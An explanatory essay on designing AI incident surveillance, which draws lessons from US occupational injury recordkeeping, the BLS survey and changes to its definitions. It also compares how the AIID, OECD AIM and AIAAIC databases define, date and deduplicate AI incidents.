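# Designing AI incident surveillance: lessons from occupational injury statistics

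## What a count of harms is made of

Incident surveillance is the continuing collection, coding and analysis of reports of harm, with the aim of preventing more of it. The term comes from public health. Governments have run surveillance of workplace injuries for decades. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system contributed to harm. Counts of these incidents are much newer, and the people who run them must decide, as labour statisticians did long ago, what counts as a case, how to record its cause, what to divide the count by, and whether to make reporting compulsory. Researchers have also studied in depth how the workplace counts go wrong, and that work is the main reason to read the older field alongside the newer one.

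The CDC, the US public health agency, defines public health surveillance as the "ongoing, systematic collection, analysis, and interpretation of health data", tied to planning public health work and to prevention. The National Academies' *A Smarter National Surveillance System for Occupational Safety and Health* (2018) explains a near-identical definition term by term. "Systematic" means that the methods stay consistent over time. "Ongoing" means that collection continues, or at least recurs, so that patterns and trends can be seen. Surveillance is complete only when the information reaches someone who can act on it and that person uses it for prevention, so a file of accident reports that nobody analyses does not qualify.

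### From an injury to a statistic

If a warehouse worker wrenches her back lifting a crate, several people have to act before her injury can appear in a national statistic.

A worker injured while handling a crate has to notice the injury and connect it with the crate. That is easy if the pain comes at once and harder if it develops over a week. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), an influential American report on medical error, describes the same problem with drug reactions, which doctors tend to miss when they occur long after the dose. It also describes how staff come to treat a badly designed device's constant malfunctions as a normal nuisance and work around them, so a common failure can be harder to notice than a rare one.

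Then she has to tell someone. She may fear for her job, or doubt that anything will come of it. If she does tell her supervisor, a clerk must decide whether the injury belongs in the log that US rules require most larger employers to keep. In interviews that the National Academies cite, many record-keepers showed a limited grasp of these rules. A coder then gives the case a standard event code, such as overexertion in lifting, which describes how the injury happened and assigns no blame. If her employer is among the roughly 250,000 establishments in that year's government survey, the case enters the national estimate. Finally, a statistician divides the estimate by the hours worked.

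An injury must get through every early stage to be counted, so the losses compound. Suppose workers notice eight in ten of their injuries, report seven in ten of those they notice, and clerks correctly record nine in ten of those they hear about. Then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, so about half the injuries are missing from the log even though no stage loses more than three in ten. Real losses are often this large or larger. According to the National Academies' summary of studies of American employers' logs, the undercount (the gap between the cases that meet the definition and the cases in the data) ranges from 20 to 70 percent. The World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) cites a research estimate that hospital reporting systems pick up 7 to 15 percent of adverse events.

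The same steps apply when a chatbot user follows bad advice about a drug dose, but the first ones are probably harder. The user has to realise that the advice was wrong and that it caused the harm, and there is no supervisor to tell. If the story reaches a journalist, an editor at a public database may find it and enter it, possibly long after the event.

### The count identity

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, name three things that a raw count of AI incidents mixes together: how much people use the systems, how often use does harm, and how likely anyone is to observe and report the harm. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, arrive at the same three. As a multiplication:

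**recorded count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × probability that a harm is recorded**

or, in symbols, C = E × h × p. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as hours worked, miles driven or conversations held.

By definition, the count C equals exposure times h times p, where h is the number of harms divided by exposure and p is the share of those harms that ends up in the data. This holds only after someone removes duplicates and entries that do not meet the definition of a harm, which can be most of the work for a database built on news reports. A rise in C alone does not show which of the three factors changed, or whether they moved in opposite directions.

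In a hypothetical example, use of an AI service triples over two years, the harm per use halves, and a surge in press interest doubles the chance that any given harm gets into the database.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (E) | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | × 3 |
| Harms per 10,000 uses (h) | 2 | 1 | × ½ |
| Actual harms (E × h) | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Share of harms recorded (p) | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
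| Recorded count (C) | 20 | 60 | × 3 |
| Recorded count per million uses (C ÷ E) | 20 | 20 | no change |

The count triples even though each use is twice as safe. Actual injuries rise by half, from 200 to 300, so a newspaper that reported a threefold rise in harm would be wrong. A company that said its product had become safer would be right about each use but would omit the 100 additional injuries.

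The last row is the one people tend to miss. Dividing by exposure removes E and leaves h × p, so an analyst who does the responsible thing and computes a rate sees a flat line where the danger of each use has in fact halved. The comparison between the years is

(C₂ ÷ E₂) ÷ (C₁ ÷ E₁) = (h₂ ÷ h₁) × (p₂ ÷ p₁)

and the second bracket disappears only if the chance of recording stayed the same. Mengesha and colleagues lean on this cancellation. They argue that trends are more trustworthy than levels, because a stable bias drops out when one period is set against another. That seems right as far as it goes, and everything then hangs on the word "stable".

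Reporting rates are often unstable, especially when a system is new. The Institute of Medicine found that Colorado's compulsory reporting scheme for hospital errors received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later. Most of that increase surely came from changes in reporting rather than in hospital safety. The same report mentions an experiment in which organisers paid people to file reports. The number of reports rose, but the increase did not last once the payments stopped. Press attention can presumably cause a similar temporary rise in AI incident reports.

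Harm and harm per use can also move in opposite directions outside a made-up table. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the number in which a chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, grew by a factor of about 1.7. On those figures, the average conversation became safer even though total harm grew.

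Because p is an average, it can hide considerable differences between kinds of harm. The American census of fatal work injuries, which checks death certificates against police reports, news stories and other records, is regarded as authoritative, while employers' logs miss many lesser injuries. But severe injuries can also go unreported. The National Academies note that employers in Massachusetts reported fewer than half of work-related amputations. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based collections of AI incidents over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow and diffuse harm.

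### Numerator and denominator

An incidence rate is the number of new cases over a stated period divided by exposure. The cases are the numerator and the exposure is the denominator. For workplace injuries the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's labour statistics office, uses

incidence rate = (injuries and illnesses × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

where 200,000 is what 100 employees would work at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. The multiplication only puts the answer into a readable unit, cases per 100 full-time workers. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own worked example, a fictional firm with 11 cases over 130,000 hours has a rate of 16.9. Five of the 11 kept the worker away from the job, and counting only those gives 7.7. The firm and its hours are the same in both sums, and the rate falls by more than half because the rule for the numerator changed.

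Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries. Their definition of "incident" includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. They cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody. At that rate, a hospital that switched from their definition to one requiring harm would count about four-fifths fewer incidents.

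Denominators involve choices too. Until 2008 the US rate of fatal injuries at work was based on the number of people employed. Since then it has been based on hours worked, which are a better measure of exposure because someone who works ten hours a week has a quarter of the exposure of someone who works forty. The numerator and the denominator also have to cover the same people. The US survey of non-fatal injuries leaves out the self-employed, among others, so a rate that divided its cases by the hours of the whole workforce would be too low.

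AI has no measure of exposure as settled as hours worked. An analyst could divide a chatbot's harms by its users, conversations, messages or hours of use, and these rates will diverge if conversations get longer. Usually, though, the analyst has no good figure for any of these denominators. Companies seldom publish how many people use a system or how many decisions it makes, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incident databases cannot measure risk without that information and the rate at which people report incidents.

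Even properly calculated rates need care when used to compare organisations. American private employers recorded 2.3 cases per 100 full-time workers in 2024, according to the State of Oregon's summary of the national survey. A firm with a rate of 16.9 may be far more dangerous than average, or it may record its cases more thoroughly. The Institute of Medicine warns that some organisations report more than others because they care more about safety or have better internal systems.

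### Learning and accountability

People collect reports of harm to learn how to prevent similar harm or to hold someone responsible. The Institute of Medicine thought these purposes were compatible in principle but hard to serve together in practice, and recommended separate systems. Mandatory reporting to a state authority would cover deaths and serious injuries, and the results would be public. Voluntary, confidential reporting would cover near misses and minor harm, with legal protection for what people disclosed. Wei and Heim found that few systems try to serve both purposes.

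The count identity shows why the two are awkward to combine. A penalty for a high count gives an organisation a reason to lower h by making the work safer, as intended, but it also gives the organisation and its staff a reason to lower p. Both responses reduce the count, and the regulator cannot tell them apart from the count alone. The World Health Organization warns that if managers use reports to punish individual nurses and doctors, staff will hide mistakes and more patients will die.

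The standard example of a system for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots send confidential accounts of near misses. The aviation regulator funds it, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to their regulator. It has received more than two million reports, but the count hardly matters for learning, and the system may issue an alert after a single report if the problem is serious enough. The design is not easy to transfer to other industries. When the railway regulator set up a copy, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, as Wei and Heim report.

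Requiring companies to report harm can reduce it as well as reveal it. Wei and Heim cite research on American state laws that make companies report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 percent on average, possibly because firms that expected to have to report took more care. But a mandate does not guarantee a full count. Some experts cited by the Institute of Medicine even say that all reporting is ultimately voluntary, since people can evade a mandate. The Institute's report put the American workplace log in its own category, "mandatory internal reporting with audit". Employers had to keep the log and show it to inspectors but, except for the gravest accidents, did not routinely have to send the record anywhere.

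### Who keeps the record

Several independent sources count workplace injuries. Employers keep logs, which feed the national survey; insurers hold workers' compensation claims; hospitals and clinics keep medical records; and household surveys, such as Britain's Labour Force Survey, collect reports from workers without going through their employers. AI incidents have fewer sources. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (OECD AIM) and AIAAIC gather what becomes publicly known, regulators receive reports under a few narrow laws, and developers publish some of what they observe on their own systems, which is only part of what happens there.

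Wei and Heim note that commentators who want voluntary reporting of AI incidents often propose aviation's system as the model. Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues borrow instead from disease surveillance, which is a sensible source for the statistics of delay and under-reporting. But a doctor who reports a case of measles did not cause it and usually has nothing to lose by reporting it. An employer, by contrast, chooses the machines and the pace of work, and makes the initial decision about whether an injury goes into the log. It also supplies the hours worked, so it provides both the numerator and the denominator of the injury rate by which it will be judged. An AI developer that reports on its own models is in much the same position, because it trains the system, sets the safeguards, and holds the usage data needed to calculate any rate.

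The comparison is weaker for the public databases, whose editors have no stake in a low number and no access to developers' records. It is also weaker where a developer has sold its model to another company, which deals with the people the model harms. AI so far mostly lacks the independent records that exist for workplace injuries. Insurers and hospitals keep their own records of many of these injuries, so researchers have been able to check employers' figures and measure how far short they fall.

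## The American injury log: deciding what counts as a case

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, wrote the rules for employers' injury logs (29 CFR Part 1904). The person who keeps the log at a warehouse or restaurant is unlikely to be a doctor or lawyer, so it helps that most of the rules depend on plain facts, such as whether someone had stitches.

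### Four questions

When an employer hears that something has happened to a worker, someone must first decide whether the worker has an injury or illness. Under OSHA's *Recording criteria*, an injury or illness goes into the log only if it is work-related, new and serious enough.

The causal test is broad. According to OSHA's *Determination of work-relatedness*, a condition is work-related if something in the work environment caused it, contributed to it or significantly aggravated a problem the worker already had. Employers must presume that an injury is work-related if it results from an event at the workplace. Work need not be the main cause, and fault is irrelevant. However, a slide in OSHA's training course *Federal Agency Injury and Illness Recordkeeping* limits the presumption to cases in which work is a discernible cause.

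The rule then lists nine exceptions. Choking on a sandwich at work does not count, but food poisoning from a meal supplied by the employer does. A crash in the company car park on the way to work does not count. The rule also gives examples for people who work at home. If someone drops a box of work documents on his foot, the injury is work-related, but if he trips over the family dog while rushing to answer a work call, it is not.

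Some exceptions exclude whole classes of harm. Employers leave out colds, flu and anything intentionally self-inflicted. They also leave out mental illness, unless the worker volunteers a qualified professional's opinion that it is work-related.

The test for a new case is meant to keep employers from recording the same injury several times. According to the University of Wisconsin System's *Determination of new cases*, a case is new if the worker has never had a recorded injury of the same type to the same part of the body, or if she had recovered completely from the earlier one and something at work brought the symptoms back. Deciding whether she had recovered completely takes some judgement, and OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* direct the employer to consider how long ago the symptoms stopped and what the affected part looks like.

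The severity test reduces the number of cases further. The federal regulation *General recording criteria* (eCFR) requires an entry if the worker dies, loses consciousness, misses at least a day of work after the day of the injury, has to do restricted work or a different job, or needs treatment beyond first aid. Employers must also record a few diagnoses, including cancer and broken bones, even without any of these outcomes.

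OSHA defines these terms precisely. Work is restricted if the worker cannot work a full day or cannot do a task she normally does at least once a week. First aid is a closed list of 14 treatments, which includes massage but not physiotherapy. Any treatment not on the list is medical treatment, whoever gives it.

### Two borderline injuries

A cook in a small restaurant slices her palm. A doctor cleans the wound, gives her a tetanus injection, closes the cut with butterfly bandages and sends her back to work, and the next day she does all her usual tasks. The injury is new and happened at work, so whether the employer must record it depends only on its severity. All three treatments are on the first-aid list. They count as first aid even when a doctor gives them, so the employer does not record the injury. The employer would have had to record it if the doctor had put in a single stitch, or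 had advised her to take an over-the-counter painkiller at prescription strength, even if she ignored the advice.

The warehouse worker who wrenched her back lifting a crate is a harder case if she had strained it in her garden a month earlier. The old strain is a pre-existing condition, so the new pain is work-related only if the lifting significantly aggravated it. OSHA considers an aggravation significant if it results in death, loss of consciousness, time away or restricted work that would not otherwise have happened, or new or changed medical treatment. Suppose she lifts the crate on a Friday afternoon, rests all weekend, and works a normal shift on Monday without having had any treatment. When a worker is hurt on a Friday and returns on Monday, the employer records the case only if a doctor or other licensed professional indicates that she should not have worked, or should have done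 only restricted work, over the weekend. Her injury does not count as a case because no professional indicated this.

Now suppose she calls a doctor on Saturday morning, and the doctor says the lifting has made her back worse and she should not work before Monday. The employer must record a case with two days away from work, because the count runs in calendar days and starts the day after the injury. Her back is in the same state in both versions, but only in this one does a professional hear about it, and that may depend more on her health insurance than on her back.

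Because the threshold for recording an injury is observable, two clerks who look at the same stitched hand should reach the same answer, but they record the treatment and not the damage. Employers also have some control over how a case is classified, since they can offer an injured worker light duties instead of sending her home. Among cases with days away, restricted work or a job transfer, the share with only restriction or transfer rose from 21 percent in 1992 to 40 percent in 2011, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*. Cases with only restriction or transfer are included in the total but not in the count of days-away cases, which people often read as the count of serious injuries.

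### From a sample of logs to a national estimate

The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses these logs to produce the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses. The first difficulty is that most workplaces have no log. The Bureau explains that about 9.5 million establishments fall within the survey's scope, but only about 1.5 million employers routinely keep records, because OSHA exempts employers with fewer than 11 staff and those in low-hazard industries. So each December the Bureau and its state partners write to a sample of exempt employers, who must keep a log for the coming year.

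Statisticians sort establishments by state, ownership, industry and size, then draw the sample at random within each group. They take more from groups that are large or whose injury rates vary widely, because extra returns reduce the error most there. The planned 2025 sample was about 228,800 establishments, or 2.4 percent of the total. Employers copy the figures from their logs onto the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 SOII Long Form* and must return it within 30 days, even if nobody was hurt.

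Each return then represents others like it. If a group contains 400 warehouses and the Bureau samples 20, each sampled warehouse represents 20, so each case in its log counts as 20. If four of the 20 do not reply, and those four account for a fifth of the sampled warehouses' employment, the statisticians multiply the weight of the rest by 1.25, and each case counts as 25. They also adjust for freak events. In the Bureau's own example, poisonous gas gets into a dental office's ventilation, and the office then represents only itself rather than a few dozen offices.

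Scaling up for missing replies works only if the employers who don't reply resemble those who do. The Bureau checked this in 2013 for state and local government offices, which in some states are free to decline. The offices that a model predicted were likely to respond had fewer cases than the others but higher rates. The Bureau did not correct for this because such offices made up only 1.3 percent of the survey. In a wholly voluntary scheme for AI incidents, the same doubt would apply to every entry.

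The survey leaves out the self-employed, farms with fewer than 11 employees, domestic workers, unpaid family workers and the federal government, including the postal service. It therefore covers a courier who is an employee but not an independent contractor on the same route. Mine and railway regulators supply the figures for those industries. The estimates cover 93 percent of private-sector employment and 87 percent of public-sector employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

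The Bureau calculates the published rate by multiplying the number of cases by 200,000 and dividing by hours worked, which gives cases per 100 full-time workers. If the cook's restaurant has the equivalent of 20 full-time staff, they work 40,000 hours a year. Assuming no other cases that year, the restaurant's rate is zero if the cook gets butterfly bandages, but 1 × 200,000 ÷ 40,000 = 5.0 if the cook gets a stitch, which is more than twice the national average. Rates for single small workplaces mostly reflect chance, but minor differences in treatment also affect the national figure.

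### The latest figures

Private employers reported 2.4 million injuries and illnesses for 2025, 3.0 percent fewer than for 2024 and the lowest number since the series began in 2003. The rate was 2.3 cases per 100 full-time workers, the same as in 2024. These figures and the yearly counts below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (18 November 2026).

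| Thousands of cases | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All injuries and illnesses | 2,814.0 | 2,654.7 | 2,804.2 | 2,488.4 | 2,414.2 |
| Injuries | 2,686.8 | 2,110.1 | 2,343.6 | 2,340.4 | 2,304.8 |
| Respiratory illnesses | 10.8 | 428.7 | 365.0 | 54.0 | 17.5 |

The total has fallen three years in a row and is down 390,000 since 2022. Respiratory illnesses account for 347,500 of that drop, or 89 percent, and injuries for only 38,800. Most of the recent improvement comes from the end of the pandemic, which affected these statistics because the exception for colds and flu does not cover other contagious diseases caught at work. Injuries in 2024 were almost the same as in 2022, but when the 2024 figures came out, lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Workplace Injuries Plunge After Enforcement, Culture Shift* (2026) mentioned Covid-19 and also credited safety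 culture and OSHA's focus on dangerous industries.

The government shutdown delayed the survey's 2024 results, normally due in November, until 22 January 2026 (Mehta 2026, *Fatal and Nonfatal Injuries at Longtime Low, 2026 BLS Report Reveals*). In a letter dated 5 November 2025, Rogers (2025), the acting head of safety statistics at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, told employers whom the Bureau had asked to keep records for 2025 that they would not receive the survey "due to a program change". The Bureau says it dropped 2,669 establishments, although the private and public counts it lists add up to 3,524. All were in the eight states that do not run the survey themselves.

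Staff numbers fell by more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics went from 2,019 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal 2025 to 1,773 in fiscal 2026, and the division that covers injuries, pay and benefits shrank by 16 percent, from 336 to 282. The American Statistical Association estimated that the whole Bureau had lost 22 percent of its staff since fiscal 2024. The budget request for 2027 would make the recent reductions permanent.

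Losing about one percent of the sample should hardly affect the headline rate. The rate's margin of error was 0.02 in the 2023 survey, against a target of less than 0.10. But that margin covers only the error from sampling employers, not the injuries that employers failed to log. Having fewer staff could harm accuracy more than the smaller sample if they have less time to query suspicious returns.

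### When the definition changes

Trends in these figures are meaningful only if employers apply the same definitions every year. OSHA's revised definitions took effect on 1 January 2002, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics cautioned in *Recordkeeping changes affect the Occupational Injury and Illness data* that the logs reflected both the year's injuries and "the employer's understanding of which cases are work related". In *Occupational injury and illness*, Wiatrowski (2004) described comparing the old and new series as challenging.

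Officials have been less careful when announcing good news. When the 2007 figures came out, the head of OSHA said that "employees are now safer in the workplace than ever before" and that the results validated the agency's efforts, according to ISHN's *Chao and Foulke issue statements on 2007 workplace injury and illness rates*.

In 2007 two researchers published an estimate of how much of the earlier decline came from changes in the rules. They used the survey's private-industry counts for 1992 to 2003, when recorded cases fell from 6.8 million to 4.4 million. Join-point regression, a method that uses software to find the years where a trend line bends, showed two bends. Cases fell by 0.5 percent a year up to 1994, 3.1 percent a year from 1995 to 2000 and 8.3 percent a year from 2001 to 2003.

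The later bend fits the 2002 revision, which in most respects narrowed the definition of a recordable case. The earlier one fits a change in data collection, not in definitions. In 1995 OSHA began to collect employers' data mainly by post and electronically, and the researchers suspected that employers inferred, correctly, that inspectors would seldom ask to see the original records.

At the pace of 1992 to 1994, cases would have fallen by about 408,000 over the whole period, but they fell by 2.4 million. The researchers attributed the other 2 million, 83 percent of the decline, to the changes in recordkeeping.

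Other data gave reason to doubt that work had become so much safer. The share of the workforce in high-risk industries fell only from 29.2 to 25.2 percent. Estimates based on emergency department data, which do not rely on employers' logs, put work injuries at 3.3 million in 1996 and 3.4 million in 2003. An Illinois trauma registry showed no significant fall in severe work injuries between 1995 and 2003, and deaths at work nationally fell by just 8.3 percent between 1992 and 2003.

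The evidence that the rules had some effect is much stronger than the evidence for the 83 percent figure. That figure depends on the trend over a three-year baseline, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that trend runs from a fall of 3.05 percent a year to a rise of 2.05 percent. If cases had already been falling by 3.05 percent a year, 11 more years at that pace would have removed about 2 million of them, and the rules would account for less than a fifth of the decline. The researchers also worked mainly with counts. When they used rates instead, the change in trend in 1995 remained, but the one in 2001 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.069). They attributed this to a bias in the rates, because the survey undercounts injuries but not hours. The recession that began in 2001 may also have reduced cases, although they calculated that manufacturing cases fell about three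 times as fast as manufacturing jobs.

So the recordkeeping changes probably produced a good part of the apparent safety gain, but these data can't show exactly how much. It would be better to have a sample of employers classify one year's injuries under both definitions. The ratio of the two counts would measure the break directly.

Failing that, a statistical office can at least mark the break in its figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still does this for mining, where the figures do not reflect the 2002 changes. In a footnote to its November 2026 release, it warns readers not to compare mines with other industries. Elsewhere in the release, it cautions readers about new industry codes, which mainly affect retail and information companies.

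### What carries over to AI

A register of AI incidents would gain most from copying the log's combination of a broad causal test and a severity threshold that outsiders can check. It may be impossible to prove that a chatbot's advice was the main cause of an overdose. Under a test like OSHA's, an editor would need to decide only that the advice discernibly contributed, and researchers could argue later about how much. A threshold such as a hospital admission, an arrest or a stated sum of money lost would keep out trivial cases such as bad restaurant recommendations. It would also miss people who never sought help, just as the log misses the warehouse worker who stayed on her sofa.

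OSHA's presumption is harder to apply to AI because it depends on there being a workplace. An AI product has no premises, and a user may act on an answer a week after reading it. The exceptions need even more care, because a register that copied them would leave out self-harm and most mental illness, which are among the most serious harms people fear from chatbots.

Definitions of an AI incident will probably change more often than OSHA's have, because the technology changes more often. Public databases are easier to update for a new definition than employers' logs. Nobody can use a 1999 log to recover the cuts and sprains that the employer left out, but database editors who keep their source reports can apply a new definition to old events. If the new definition is broader, they will also need the reports they rejected.

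## Three AI incident databases built from public reports

Many employers must keep an injury log, but no one is required to report to the three best-known public databases of AI incidents. All three draw on what journalists, courts and regulators have already published. Editors choose the entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and in AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (OECD AIM), which is several times larger than AIID, uses software to select its entries.

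### From an article to an entry

The first compilers of the AI Incident Database (AIID) searched Google for keywords and read the promising links on the first three pages of results, according to the database's history of the project. Most entries now start when a contributor reads a news story and submits it, though some contributors use keyword alerts. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named people.

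An editor then decides what to do with the article. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a source document, and an incident is the editors' own short account of an event, to which they can attach any number of reports. If a newspaper covers a crash and a regulator later investigates it, AIID should have two reports and one incident.

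To qualify, an article must describe a specific event in which an identifiable AI system played a causal role in harm or near harm, and at least one source must support the account. A forecast of future harm does not qualify because no event has occurred. A leak of staff data from an AI project does not qualify if weak passwords caused it rather than the AI. A legal brief with invented citations qualifies only once a lawyer files it in court.

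OECD AIM starts from Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps as of September 2025. The monitor took events tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day. OpenAI's small language model GPT-4o mini discarded those that seemed irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o used a summary of each remaining event to classify it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models then classified each article separately, and the event took the most common label. So an event first labelled an incident became a hazard if two of its three articles were labelled hazards.

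Another model used three articles from different outlets to write a title and details such as the type of harm. Finally, the software found the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decided whether the new event belonged with any of them. The OECD gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards found per day, about 10 and about 30.

The OECD has used this procedure since November 2024. Before that, it used older machine-learning methods, and it has been reclassifying the earlier entries with the new procedure.

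AIAAIC works more like AIID. It accepts submissions from the public, draws mainly on news and trade media, and has people review the entries.

In spring 2026 AIID held 1,460 incidents, and OECD AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By September AIID's incident numbers had reached 1,697 (AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*), but the total is lower because editors retire numbers when they merge entries. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled the three databases that month and found 2,872 distinct incidents since 2016 in AIID and AIAAIC combined. At most about 1,700 of these can be in AIID, so more than 1,000 must be only in AIAAIC.

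### Three definitions

AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is "implicated". The OECD defines it as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several listed harms. AIAAIC's definition covers "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and "causes or potentially causes harm", as quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

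| | AIID | OECD AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of harm | An allegation is enough | The harm must be actual, but the OECD does not verify the news reports | The event must be public |
| Near misses | Count as incidents | Count separately, as hazards | Count as incidents |
| Link to AI | The system is "implicated" | The system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm | The definition does not mention AI |
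| Harms that qualify | Harm to people, property or the environment, read broadly | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Harm from a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |

In practice, the databases' standards of proof differ less than their definitions suggest. AIID openly records allegations, and its editors add words such as "reportedly" to the titles. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, but its software relies only on news articles, many of which also report allegations.

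The databases differ more on near misses. Suppose a fraudster clones a man's voice and persuades his mother to send money, but a bank clerk stops the transfer. AIID would count this as an incident, because someone outside the system prevented the loss. AIAAIC's wording would also cover it. OECD AIM would probably record a hazard, unless the articles focused on the mother's distress. If a robot detects its own fault and shuts down, AIID usually does not count the event even as near harm, because the built-in safeguard worked.

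To decide whether a harm is linked to AI, Atherton and McGregor have editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The American test for workplace injuries is easier to meet because work only has to contribute to the injury. If software refuses a family's benefit claim and a clerk applying the same rules would have refused it too, the software contributed to the harm but arguably fails the but-for test. Editors often cannot know what the clerk would have done. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) conceded in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that such knowledge may be unattainable.

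AIID sets a low bar for severity. A corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension can qualify, but a chatbot outage does not, even if thousands of users complain, unless it has a serious consequence. If AIAAIC's curators took the word "sudden" in its definition literally, they would exclude harm that develops slowly.

### One incident or thousands

Sidhu and colleagues still list the unit of count as an open problem. They ask when an incident begins and ends, whether repeats of a failure count once or many times, and how to count harm that one model causes across many people.

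Under AIID's rules, an app that thousands of people use to make fake nude images of people they know could add dozens of incidents to the total, or one, or none, depending on how the abuse comes to light. If police arrest one man for making images of several women, that counts as one incident. A 2023 case at a New Jersey high school, in which fake nudes of a number of students reportedly circulated, also counts as one. If one group runs a coordinated campaign with the app, AIID can count the campaign as one incident and a well-documented attack within it as another. But if a researcher estimates that the app has thousands of victims and identifies none of them, AIID files the study as an "issue", its term for a hazard or concern without a qualifying event.

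Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a record for every image, post or target. AIID uses "variants" for repeated failures, which are distinct events with the same system, similar causes and similar harms. Paeth and colleagues saw variants as a quick way to record failures that a popular product might repeat for thousands of users. They also suggested specialised databases, such as one for political deepfakes, whose editors would know the subject well enough to tell cases apart.

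Failures that continue for years are harder to count. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. AIID records all of this as one incident, although each family's case could have been counted separately. Paeth and colleagues could not say exactly when the algorithm was first used in the decisions, or when the harm to the families ended.

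AIID's current rules define when an incident starts but not when it ends. Editors use the date of the first documented harm or, if they can't establish that, the date of a lawsuit, then of the first public report. A discriminatory system that runs for five years is therefore counted once, in its first year. Turri and Dzombak (2023), in *Why We Need to Know More*, found that AIID had fields for both a beginning and an ending date, while AIAAIC recorded only a year. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish a start date for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents.

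In the American injury log, a recurring injury counts as a new case only if the worker had completely recovered. A database could likewise count a recurring failure as a new incident only if the developer had fixed it. Editors would need to know about the fix, though, and companies do not always announce one.

### Events, victims and systems

Two cases in Allmendinger and colleagues' data show how much the unit matters. In December 2018 a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. Twenty-four workers went to hospital, and 30 more received treatment at the scene. The other case is a 2020 test of speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

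| Unit of count | Warehouse | Speech recognition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| People harmed | 54 | unknown | at least 54 |
| Systems | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The cases are equal when counted by event, but speech recognition accounts for five of the six systems. The warehouse accounts for all the victims who can be counted, though the five speech recognition products may well have failed far more people.

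An injury log has one line for each injured worker, so the warehouse accident would probably have produced at least 24 cases in the American statistics, but it is one incident in an AI database. Anyone comparing the two counts has to convert one of them first. To calculate a rate, the denominator also has to match the unit counted. Victims can be divided by users or hours of exposure, but faulty systems have to be divided by the number of systems in use.

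A single AIID entry can represent thousands of harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 12 matching entries, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six entries described individual people, and two broad accounts, one based on OpenAI's figures for its own users, accounted for nearly all the other harms. Three other entries reported safety tests. The current guide normally excludes failures that occur only in testing, so an editor might now file those three as issues.

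### Merging duplicates

OECD AIM collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. Suppose police wrongly arrest a man in March because of a face-recognition error, he sues in May, and the city settles in November. AIID should have one incident with three reports, but OECD AIM may have three incidents. Famous cases produce more late articles than obscure ones, so they probably get more duplicates.

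Mengesha and colleagues searched OECD AIM for entries about chatbots and self-harm in the United States and found eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The raw count rose almost tenfold and the cleaned count threefold, but there were too few cases to infer much about the true trend from either increase.

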